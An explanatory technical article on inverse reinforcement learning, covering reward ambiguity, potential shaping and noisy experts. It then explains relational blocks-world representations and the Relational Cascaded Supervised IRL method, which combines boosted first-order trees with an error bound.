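# Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains and Active Reward Estimation

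## Rewards, demonstrations and relational states

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert, who may be a person or another program, performs the task, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Researchers usually trace the problem to a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first formal treatment and the first algorithms.

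Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks that people find easier to do than to specify. Many people drive well, but few could say numerically how much a smooth ride matters relative to an early arrival. However, demonstrations take the expert's time, and even a complete record of the expert's behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a world that may be partly random. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy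 $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The Q-function of a policy, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every state, and $Q^{*}$, the Q-function without further qualification, is the one that belongs to optimal behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

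$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^{*}(s',b)$$

The value of an action, $Q^{*}$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knows $Q^{*}$ can act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

For example, suppose the task is to pile blocks a, b and c into one tower, in any order. The reward is 1 for every step that begins with the tower complete and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once the tower stands, an agent that leaves it alone collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If a sits on b and c lies on the floor, moving c onto a brings no reward at that step but leads to a state with value 10, so its Q-value is 9. Waiting has a Q-value of 8.1, as does moving a onto c, because each leaves one move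 to make. Moving a to the floor leaves two moves to make, so its Q-value is 7.29.

Anyone who knows $Q^{*}$ and the dynamics can recover the reward by subtracting the second term on the right of the Bellman equation from the left-hand side. Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, stress this one-to-one relation between optimal Q-functions and rewards. The inverse problem is therefore difficult because behaviour reveals which action has the highest Q-value in a state but not the Q-values themselves, and many Q-functions give the same action the highest value.

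### The inverse problem

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm takes a Markov decision process without its reward, together with a set of demonstrations, and returns a reward function for which the demonstrated actions are optimal. Some algorithms need the exact dynamics, while others need only samples of them. Munzer and colleagues, for example, allow a second set of recorded steps from a non-expert, which the algorithm can use to learn the effects of actions.

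Imitation learning is a simpler way to use demonstrations, because it learns directly which action goes with which state. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward and then plans with it, and planning takes a lot of computation. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) point out in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the search for a suitable reward typically means solving the decision process many times. The extra computation is worthwhile when the world changes. Munzer and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes wear with age. A copied policy would keep braking as the expert did in the new car, whereas a learner that has the reward can work out afresh when to brake. A reward can also be much shorter than the behaviour it explains. Building a tower takes a fairly complex policy, but the goal can be described in one line that a human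 operator can read and check.

What must be true of a reward for the expert's policy $\pi$ to be optimal? For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell found an exact condition, which Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected discounted reward of following $\pi$ from state $s$. Then, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

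$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as good as those any other action leads to. With the policy and the dynamics fixed, $V^{\pi}$ is a linear function of the reward, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. If two reward functions satisfy all of them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at the zero reward, which satisfies every inequality trivially.

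### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They dealt with it by preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can compute. This preference yields a single answer, but it comes from the algorithm's designers, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports it. More data does not solve the problem, because even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit to Russell's 1998 paper.

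In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Martin lists three sources of the ambiguity. The first is a constant reward, which explains any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. The second is rescaling, since a reward $R$ and its multiple $5R$ rank all policies alike. The third is potential shaping, which is less obvious.

Potential shaping adds to the reward a term built from an arbitrary function of the state, the potential $\Phi$. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the term is

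$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. On arriving in $s'$ the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and on leaving it one step later the agent loses $\Phi(s')$. The loss is discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory only the first term, $-\Phi(s)$, remains, and it doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The Q-value of every action in state $s$ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. Munzer and colleagues give an equivalent form of the theorem, in which adding any function $t(s)$ of the state to a Q-function leaves the behaviour it describes unchanged.

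The shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the three-block example, let $\Phi$ be the height of the tallest tower. When a is on b and c is on the floor, all four available actions have a reward of 0 before shaping. After shaping, moving c onto a has a reward of 0.7, waiting has −0.2, and taking a down has −1.1. A reader might conclude from these numbers that the expert values height for its own sake, and no demonstration of optimal behaviour in this world could rule that out.

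The theorem's converse is that other additive changes to the reward may change the optimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the forward half of the result to Porteus in 1975 and call the converse partial, because its proof requires a rich enough set of possible transitions. In one particular world, many more changes preserve the optimal policy. For example, a penalty of 100 for taking a down to the floor would not change an optimal expert's behaviour, because such an expert never takes a down. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) goes beyond shaping to characterise all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

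Whether this ambiguity matters in practice depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. No algorithm that works from those data can choose between rewards in the same group. If they all share their optimal policies, a learner that only needs to act well can use any of them. The ambiguity does harm when the learner uses its reward in a new world where rewards from the same group lead to different actions. The imaginary fine of 100, for example, has no effect until someone glues block c to the floor and makes its top too narrow for block a. The only way to build the tower is then to take a down to the floor, put b on c and put a back on b, and a learner whose reward included the fine would never start.

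Even shaping can cause problems when the dynamics change if a learner stores its reward as a function of state and action alone. The term $F$ depends on the next state, so the stored reward averages $F$ over the old dynamics, and the cancellation fails under the new ones. But a change of conditions can also provide evidence about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that when experts choose with some randomness, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrow down the rewards that remain possible after observing a single setting.

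### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts slip, and a learner that took every action to be optimal might find that only a constant reward fits the record. Lopes and colleagues instead assume a noisily rational expert, also known as Boltzmann-rational, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\eta Q^{*}(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the optimal Q-function for the reward $R$, and the noise parameter $\eta \geq 0$ sets how closely the expert's choices follow it. At $\eta = 0$ the expert picks actions at random. As $\eta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, and in the limit the expert never errs. Lopes and colleagues describe $\eta$ as the learner's confidence in the demonstration. They measure how well a reward explains a set of demonstrations by treating the choices as independent and multiplying their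 probabilities.

The table applies the formula to the three-block example, in the state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor.

| Action | Reward | Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value | Probability at η = 1 | Probability at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move c onto a | 0 | 9 | 0.7 | 7 | 50% | 98% |
| Wait | 0 | 8.1 | −0.2 | 6.1 | 20% | 1% |
| Move a onto c | 0 | 8.1 | −0.2 | 6.1 | 20% | 1% |
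| Move a to the floor | 0 | 7.29 | −1.1 | 5.29 | 9% | 0.02% |

Under this model, an expert's mistakes are informative. An optimal expert reveals only which action is best, but over many visits an expert with $\eta = 1$ will wait about twice as often as it takes a down, which also reveals how the inferior actions rank. Lopes and colleagues likewise point out that demonstrations with some suboptimal actions constrain the reward more tightly than perfect ones.

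The noise removes only some of the ambiguity. A constant reward now predicts random behaviour, so an expert with a steady preference is evidence against it. The imaginary fine of 100 would also be detectable, because an expert subject to it would almost never take a down. Doubling the reward doubles every Q-value, which raises the probability of the best move at $\eta = 1$ from 50% to 73%. But doubling $\eta$ has the same effect, so the demonstrations can determine only the product of $\eta$ and the reward's scale, and the learner has to assume one of them. Under fixed dynamics, no number of demonstrations, however noisy, can distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions. Shaping adds the same amount to every Q-value in a state, so the extra factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, and the two columns of Q-values in the table yield identical probabilities.

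Under this model, the learner must solve a planning problem to compute $Q^{*}$ for each candidate reward before scoring it. The difficulty of this problem depends on the number of states. The method of Lopes and colleagues assumes that the learner knows the dynamics.

### States as sets of facts

So far a state has been an item on a list. That works for three blocks but quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. Wang, Joshi and Khardon (2008), in *First Order Decision Diagrams for Relational MDPs*, explain why with a delivery problem in which trucks carry boxes between cities. A conventional encoding needs a separate true-or-false variable for each fact, such as "box 1 is in Paris" or "box 1 is on truck 1". With $n$ such variables there are $2^{n}$ possible states. The goal "some box is in Paris" has to be written as a list of alternatives, one for each box, which grows whenever a box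 is added.

A relational description represents objects and relations separately. The version used in reinforcement learning, which Munzer and colleagues adopt, goes back to Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001). It starts from a set of objects and a set of predicates, which are named properties or relations such as on(X, Y), true when X lies on Y. A predicate applied to objects or variables is an atom. Capital letters stand for variables and lowercase letters for particular objects, so replacing the variables in on(X, Y) with objects, which is called grounding, can give on(a, b). A relational state is the set of all variable-free atoms that are currently true, and any atom missing from the set is false.

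Actions work the same way. The action move(X, Y) is a template that the agent must ground, for instance as move(c, a), before carrying it out. Logical rules define when a grounded action is possible and what it changes, and the same rules apply to any number of objects. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a relational Markov decision process as a family of ordinary ones, with one member for each choice of objects, such as two boxes or three. A solution written with variables can hold for the whole family. Statements that use variables in place of object names are usually called "lifted".

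### The blocks world

The standard test bed is the blocks world, which planning researchers have used for decades. Its objects are blocks and a floor. In the version that Munzer and colleagues use, on(X, Y) has the meaning just given, clear(X) is true when X is a block with nothing on top of it, and block(X) and floor(X) state what kind of thing X is. Two further predicates give colours. The action move(X, Y) puts X on Y. X must be clear, and Y must be either clear or the floor. The only other action, wait, is always available and changes nothing, so an agent that has reached its goal can stay there.

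If f is the floor, the state from the earlier example is the set {on(a, b), on(b, f), on(c, f), clear(a), clear(c), block(a), block(b), block(c), floor(f)}. Moves can be unreliable. In *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, Gretton and Thiébaux (2004) study a variant in which every move has a 0.2 chance of dropping the block on the table, wherever the agent meant to put it.

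Munzer and colleagues define two tasks, each with a reward of 1 when its goal is met and 0 otherwise. The goal of "stack" is for all the blocks to form a single tower, and the goal of "unstack" is for every block to be on the floor. A lifted rule can express each reward for any number of blocks. For unstack, the rule is that no X and Y exist for which on(X, Y) and block(Y) are both true. For stack, the rule is that no two different blocks are on the floor.

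The number of states grows very fast with the number of blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible states: 6 with all three in one tower, 6 with a tower of two beside a single block, and 1 with three single blocks. Gretton and Thiébaux, who trained a planner on complete sets of small states, list 73 states for four blocks and 501 for five. Munzer and colleagues give about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ for fifteen.

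A table with one reward per state is barely feasible for five blocks. The same table would be useless for six, because it contains none of the six-block world's 4,051 states. The learner would need a new table and new demonstrations, although to a human observer the task has not changed. Gretton and Thiébaux note that planners, too, usually start from scratch when an instance has even marginally more or fewer states.

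To handle large state spaces, most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms describe each state by a fixed list of numerical features and make the reward a weighted sum of them, according to Munzer and colleagues. The learner then estimates a few weights instead of a long table. Munzer and colleagues argue that this form does not suit states made of logical facts. If the features are the atoms themselves, five blocks need 25 features for on and 5 for clear, while fifteen blocks need 225 and 15, so weights learned for five blocks cannot simply be reused for fifteen. The weights of on(a, b) and on(b, a) are also learned separately, so even if the expert does not care which block is which, the learner has to discover the same fact for every pair. A designer could add features that apply to any number of blocks, such as the number of towers, but choosing them well would require already knowing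 most of what the learner was supposed to infer from the demonstrations.

Rewards are also easier to lift than Q-functions. Gretton and Thiébaux observe that when a goal concerns all objects of some kind, the number of distinct values of the optimal value function often rises with the number of objects. In Unstack, for example, a single tower of $n$ blocks is $n-1$ moves away from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is $10 \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$, so each additional block adds a value that does not occur in any smaller world. The reward is either 0 or 1 at every size. There is therefore good reason to learn the reward when one compact function has to transfer from small worlds to large ones.

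If a learned reward applied only to worlds with a fixed number of blocks, an expert would have to demonstrate the task again for each new number. Munzer and colleagues reduce this need with a relational representation, which lets a reward learned in a few small worlds hold in larger ones. They present their algorithm as the first for inverse reinforcement learning with relational states. Lopes and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations by letting the learner choose the states in which the expert shows what to do, so the expert doesn't have to demonstrate what the learner could already have predicted.

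## Learning a relational reward in three supervised steps

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms guess a reward, compute the optimal policy for it, compare that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the guess. Munzer and colleagues follow Neu and Szepesvári (2009) in grouping these algorithms as trajectory matching. The algorithms differ in how they measure the mismatch. Policy Matching minimises the distance between the computed policy and the expert's, while Maximum Entropy IRL compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. Each adjustment requires solving another decision process. Boularias, Kober and Peters point out in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that even a near-optimal policy for each candidate reward is hard to find when the state space is large or continuous. Solving the five-block world a hundred times is manageable, but with fifteen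 blocks a single sweep through the states would be a major computation.

The reward is usually a weighted sum of fixed features, which is a separate obstacle because a set of logical facts has no fixed length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) removes the repeated planning but still requires someone to write the list of features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's Q-function is a sum with the same weights, applied to the discounted total of each feature that the expert goes on to collect. A classifier that takes those totals as inputs can therefore learn the reward's weights directly.

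Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) introduced *Cascaded Supervised IRL* (CSI) in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. CSI splits the problem into two standard supervised learning tasks and needs no repeated planning or feature list. A classifier learns to predict the expert's action, then a regression algorithm learns a reward from numbers computed with the classifier's output. Because CSI works with many kinds of classifier and regression algorithm, Munzer and colleagues could substitute ones that accept relational states. Their version, Relational CSI (RCSI), adds a shaping step between the two tasks to make the reward easier for the regression algorithm to represent.

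### Reading a classifier's scores as Q-values

A classifier assigns labels to inputs. For imitation, the inputs are states, the labels are actions and the training examples are demonstrations. Many classifiers work by computing a score $q(s,a)$ for every action and choosing the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_C(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\, q(s,a)$$

An agent that knows $Q^{*}$ chooses its actions in the same way. Geist, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*, built on this resemblance by applying what they call a reversed Bellman equation to the scores:

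$$R_C(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} q(s',b)$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation with the reward moved to one side and $q$ in place of $Q^{*}$, so $q$ satisfies the optimality equation for the reward $R_C$ by construction. That equation has only one solution, so $q$ is the optimal Q-function for $R_C$, and the classifier's policy is exactly optimal for $R_C$ even if the classifier is poor. If the classifier agrees with the expert in most states, the expert's policy is close to optimal for $R_C$. The algorithm finds this reward without planning.

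However, the argument doesn't show that $R_C$ is what the expert cares about. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to the expert's action in every state and 0 to every other action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reversed equation turns these scores into a reward of 0.1 for each action the expert would take and −0.9 for any other. A planner given this reward would reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly, but the reward only lists the expert's choices and contains nothing about towers or floors. In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) calls the classification step "myopic" because the dynamics enter the calculation only after the classifier is trained.

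A noisy expert provides more information about the scores. Suppose the classifier turns scores into probabilities with softmax, the formula for a noisily rational expert, using $q(s,a)$ in place of $\eta Q^{*}(s,a)$. Given enough demonstrations from such an expert, the scores of a sufficiently flexible classifier will converge on $\eta Q^{*}(s,a)$ plus a term that depends only on the state. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, prove a corresponding result for a closely related model, in which the expert values some randomness in its own behaviour. In that model, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is a reward that fits the behaviour as well as possible, and all other best-fitting rewards are potential-shaped versions of it.

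If the expert never errs, a softmax classifier can always improve its fit slightly by widening the gaps between its scores, so their final size depends on how long the classifier trains and how flexible it is. Munzer and colleagues use optimal experts, so the training settings partly determine the gaps in their classifier's scores.

### Trees whose tests contain variables

RCSI builds both of its learners from first-order decision trees. An ordinary decision tree tests an example's attributes one at a time until the example reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The TILDE algorithm (Blockeel and De Raedt, 1998) replaces the attribute tests with logical formulas that contain variables. For example, the test on(X, Y) succeeds if any object in the state lies on another.

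As *Induction of Decision Trees* explains, TILDE joins the formula at each node with the formulas on the path above it to form a single query. Variables can therefore carry over from one test to the next. The following tree expresses the reward of the unstack task:

- on(X, Y)?
  - yes: block(Y)?
    - yes: reward 0
    - no: reward 1

Every block lies on something, so every state passes the first test. At the next node the full query is "on(X, Y) and block(Y)", which succeeds if any block lies on another block. TILDE checks all pairs, not just the pair it found at the first node. If no pair satisfies the query, all the blocks are on the floor.

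A variable that a test introduces can appear further down the tree only where that test has succeeded, a rule stated in *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains* (Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues, 2011). This is because a failed test leaves no object for the variable to refer to.

TILDE grows a tree from the top down. At each node it generates candidate tests by adding one or more conditions to the current query, and it keeps the candidate that best separates the training examples. When the tree predicts numbers, Natarajan and colleagues choose the test that leaves the least variance within the two resulting groups, and each leaf predicts the average of its examples. Because the search is greedy, a learner that added only one atom at a time would have no reason to choose on(X, Y), which separates nothing by itself. Adding "on(X, Y) and block(Y)" in one step avoids this problem.

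In the stack task, the tree has to establish that there is only one tower. This is awkward with tests of existence, because a query such as clear(X) succeeds whether one block is clear or five are. Munzer and colleagues therefore let TILDE count the ways to fill in a query's variables. A single tower has exactly one clear block, so one test on the count of clear(X) identifies the goal for any number of blocks.

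A rule that uses counts may also work only in worlds of one size. "Four blocks are clear" describes the unstack goal in a four-block world, but in a five-block world it describes a state in which one block still sits on another. If all of TILDE's examples have four blocks, the general rule fits them no better than the count does.

### Boosting the trees into a classifier

One small tree can rarely represent a good policy, so Natarajan and colleagues add up the outputs of many small trees, a technique known as gradient boosting. The classification step of RCSI uses their algorithm, Tree-Boosting for Relational Imitation Learning (TBRIL), to compute a score $\psi(a;\,s)$ for each available action. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities $P(a \mid s)$.

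The scores start out equal for all actions. In each round, the algorithm goes through the demonstrations and works out how a change in each score would affect the probability of the expert's choices. If the expert took action $\hat{a}$ in state $s$, the derivative of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\hat{a} \mid s)}{\partial \psi(a;\,s)} = I(a = \hat{a}) - P(a \mid s)$$

where $I$ is 1 if $a$ is the action that the expert took and 0 otherwise. The derivative is positive for the expert's action and negative for the others. The algorithm fits a small relational regression tree to these derivatives and adds the tree's predictions to the scores.

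For example, in the three-block state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor, four actions are available, so each starts with a probability of 25%. The expert moves c onto a. The derivative is 0.75 for that move and −0.25 for each of the other three actions. If a tree fits these derivatives exactly and the algorithm adds them to the scores without scaling them, the probability of the expert's move rises to about 48%. In the next round, the derivative for that move is 0.52, so the next correction is smaller.

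The variables in the tests also help when several actions are equally good. If all three blocks are on the floor, any of six moves will start the tower, but the expert can demonstrate only one at a time. An ordinary classifier with a separate label for each grounded action would treat the other five as mistakes until it had seen enough examples. Relational tests without block names give the same result for all six moves, so the tree gives them all the same prediction. In the first round, that prediction is the average of their six derivatives, about 0.02, while the prediction for waiting is −0.14. A single demonstration therefore raises the scores of all six moves relative to waiting.

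Natarajan and colleagues limit each tree to a depth of 3 and about eight leaves, and typically run 20 rounds. They found that more rounds made no difference because the derivatives had shrunk almost to zero. Munzer and colleagues wrote their own implementation with 10 trees of depth 4. It grows one series of trees for all types of action, such as moving or waiting, instead of a separate series for each type as in the original.

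TBRIL had already performed well as a method of imitation. In one test by Natarajan and colleagues, the expert takes down blocks until no tower has more than three. The training problems had 5 to 15 blocks and the test problems had 25, which can form 303,600 towers of four. Boosted relational trees predicted the expert's actions better than a single TILDE tree. Boosted trees without relational tests did far worse. Their area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, stayed below 0.35. Boosted relational trees also did better in a grid-based game, a traffic-light simulation and simulated robot football. These tests measured agreement with the expert, so they support using TBRIL for classification, but they provide little evidence about whether the gaps between its scores are suitable for computing a reward.

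Natarajan and colleagues present imitation as an alternative to learning a reward. They argue that a policy is often simple enough to learn directly, while the long-term value of a reward is hard to optimise. In chess, a beginner can copy a few good openings, but nobody can work out which opening maximises the chance of winning. RCSI doesn't remove this difficulty. It learns the reward without planning, but the learner still has to plan, or learn by trial and error, before it can act on that reward.

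### Shaping the implied rewards

The reversed Bellman equation requires the dynamics, which the learner may not know. RCSI works instead from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. For each transition it computes

$$\hat{r} = q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{b} q(s',b)$$

If the action has a random outcome, $\hat{r}$ varies with the state that happens to follow, but its average over many repetitions is $R_C(s,a)$.

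A small example with invented scores illustrates these numbers. Two blocks, a and b, are either unstacked (both on the floor) or stacked (a on b). The discount factor is 0.9. In the unstacked state, the classifier gives stacking a score of 1 and waiting a score of 0. In the stacked state, it gives waiting a score of 2 and unstacking a score of 1. The last two columns show what happens if the learner adds 1/9 to both scores in the stacked state.

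| State | Action | Score | Implied reward | Shifted score | Implied reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacked | Stack | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Unstacked | Wait | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Stacked | Wait | 2 | 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 | 2.111 | 0.211 |
| Stacked | Unstack | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.111 | 0.211 |

Before the shift, the four transitions have four different rewards, so a tree needs three tests to give each one its own leaf. The shift leaves only two values, which the single test "is a on b?" separates. Adding 0.9 to both values and dividing by 1.111 gives 0 and 1, the reward of the stack task, without changing the optimal policy.

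Adding an amount $t(s)$ to every score in a state changes the implied reward of a transition to

$$\hat{r}_t = \hat{r} + t(s) - \gamma\, t(s')$$

This is potential shaping with $-t$ as the potential. Designers normally use shaping to help an agent learn faster. Munzer and colleagues use it to choose, among rewards that explain the same behaviour, one that the regression algorithm can represent with little error.

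They express this preference as a function of the implied rewards that the learner should minimise. If the regression algorithm favours models with few non-zero weights, they suggest the sum of the rewards' absolute values. TILDE can predict only as many different values as its tree has leaves, so for RCSI they use entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the fraction of transitions whose implied reward is $v$. The entropy is 2 bits for four values with a fraction of 1/4 each, and 1 bit for two values with a fraction of 1/2 each.

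Only the states in the recorded transitions affect the entropy, so $t$ is a list of numbers, one for each of these states. Munzer and colleagues search for the best list with a simplified version of CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidate lists at random, ranks them by the criterion and concentrates later draws around the better ones. This black-box search is suitable because the entropy has no useful gradient. If the algorithm compares the rewards exactly, the entropy changes only when two of them become equal or stop being equal. In practice, the search therefore also needs a way to treat nearly equal rewards as the same, which Munzer and colleagues don't specify.

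The reward in the illustration is simple because the best action scores one point more than the other in both states. If stacking led waiting by 2 points in the unstacked state and the scores in the stacked state stayed the same, no shift could reduce the four rewards to fewer than three values. There is no particular reason to expect matching gaps from a classifier trained on an optimal expert.

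A reward with low entropy can also need a complex tree. Subtracting 1 from both scores in the stacked state also leaves two values, 0.1 and −0.9, with an entropy of 1 bit. But this reward lists the expert's choices, giving 0.1 for stacking when unstacked and waiting when stacked, and −0.9 for the other two actions. It has the same entropy as the reward that describes the goal, although a tree needs several tests on both the state and the action to express it. Munzer and colleagues present entropy as a heuristic, and this example shows one way it can fail.

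Sparse data cause a more serious problem. Suppose the records contain only the expert's two transitions, stacking and then waiting. Subtracting 1 from the scores in the unstacked state and 2 from those in the stacked state makes both implied rewards 0. The entropy is then 0, its minimum, but the reward is constant and therefore useless. This can happen whenever the records contain only one action from each state, because the shift for that state can cancel the action's reward. To prevent it, the records must include several actions from the same states and from the states those actions lead to. In a fifteen-block world, transitions drawn at random will hardly ever share a state. Shaping improved the results of Munzer and colleagues, so their search evidently didn't collapse in this way, but the entropy criterion doesn't rule it out.

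Van der Laan and colleagues resolve the same ambiguity by convention. They require the rewards in each state to average zero under weights chosen in advance. Putting all the weight on one action, for example, sets the reward of that action to zero everywhere. The convention determines the shift uniquely, and an algorithm can find it by repeating an ordinary regression a few times. They also prove bounds on the error of the resulting reward, but these hold only if the expert's reward satisfies the convention. In the two-block world, a natural convention is that waiting always has a reward of 0, and it would be wrong. The scores would then imply a reward of 10 for stacking and −10 for unstacking. An agent with this reward behaves correctly as long as towers stay up. If towers began to collapse by themselves, it would benefit from every collapse, because it could collect another 10 for rebuilding.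 RCSI instead assumes that the expert's reward is simple, which is correct for the stack and unstack tasks but would not be for every expert.

### Fitting the reward to recorded transitions

In the regression step, TILDE fits one tree to the recorded state-action pairs and their shaped rewards. The tree can test the action as well as the state, so it can give waiting beside a finished tower a different reward from taking the tower apart. Munzer and colleagues limit the tree's depth to 4, which makes it less likely to fit accidental differences between the examples. Once the tree is complete, the learner no longer needs $t$. The shifts exist only for the recorded states, and the tree extends the reward to all other states.

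The reward is represented by a single tree, which makes it easier to read than the classifier, which combines many. Van Assche and Blockeel note in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* that combining many models usually improves predictions but makes it hard to see how the combined model reaches a decision. This matters less for the classifier, whose scores are an intermediate product, than for the reward, which a person might want to check.

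The regression step also needs transitions in which someone other than the expert chose the action. In the two-block example, the expert's own transitions provide two unshaped rewards, −0.8 for stacking and 0.2 for waiting beside the finished tower. A tree could fit both perfectly with the test "is the action wait?", but it would then assign 0.2 to waiting in any state, including the unstacked one. With this reward, waiting forever is worth 2 and building the tower first is worth only 1, so the learner would never build the tower. One record of someone waiting in the unstacked state, with its implied reward of −0.9, would expose the error.

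Klein explains that, in general, the expert's transitions carry no information about the actions the expert rejected, so a regression algorithm can give those actions a higher reward than the expert's. When no other transitions are available, he takes every state in the demonstrations and adds each action the expert did not take, with an invented reward one point below the lowest reward computed from the expert's transitions. In the two-block example, the rejected actions would get −1.8. He tested this version on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to escape from a valley and on a highway driving simulator. In the valley, its performance came very close to the expert's. The invented rewards rest on the assumption that every action the expert did not take is bad, so an equally good alternative gets the same reward as a blunder. In the blocks world, where many moves are interchangeable,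 that assumption would often be false.

Munzer and colleagues instead use real transitions. They start the world in random states, take one action and record what follows. They add the expert's transitions because random sampling could easily miss important events, such as waiting in a goal state. Random actions are easy to run in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous for a physical robot.

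Random transitions show which state follows which action, but the implied reward also depends on the scores in both states. If the expert never visited those states, the classifier must generalise their scores from the states the expert did visit. An error in the score at $s'$ directly affects the reward of the action that leads there, and more random transitions would not correct it.

### The error guarantee

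Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the reward that CSI returns, provided that both learners make small errors. Klein's thesis gives the bound in full and credits the proof to Bilal Piot. Let $\hat{R}$ be the reward after regression, $V^{*}_{\hat{R}}(s)$ the value of optimal behaviour under it and $V^{E}_{\hat{R}}(s)$ the value of the expert's policy under it. Then

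$$0 \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\!\left[V^{*}_{\hat{R}}(s) - V^{E}_{\hat{R}}(s)\right] \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_C\,\Delta q + \epsilon_R\,(1 + C)}{1-\gamma}$$

The average is over $\rho_E$, the expert's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time that the expert spends in each state. The other quantities are:

- $\epsilon_C$, the probability that the classifier disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from $\rho_E$.
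- $\Delta q$, the largest difference between the highest and the lowest score in any one state.
- $\epsilon_R$, the average absolute error of the regression in states drawn from $\rho_E$, for whichever policy makes this error largest.
- $C$, a coefficient that grows as the policy that is optimal for $\hat{R}$ leads to states that the expert rarely visits. It is close to 1 when the two policies are similar.

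The proof compares $\hat{R}$ with $R_C$, the reward the scores would give without regression error. Replacing one with the other changes the value of the expert's policy by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ on average and the value of the optimal policy by at most $C\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. Under $R_C$, the classifier's policy is optimal, so the expert loses value only in states where the expert and the classifier disagree. Each disagreement lowers the value by at most $\Delta q$, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for disagreements at later steps.

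If both errors are zero and the expert visits every state, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for $\hat{R}$, which rules out the constant reward. With realistic errors, the bound is fairly loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the classifier disagrees with the expert 5% of the time, $\Delta q$ is 1, the regression error is 0.02 and $C$ is 1, the expert's shortfall could be as much as 0.9. That is nearly as much as the expert would lose by wasting one move in the two-block example.

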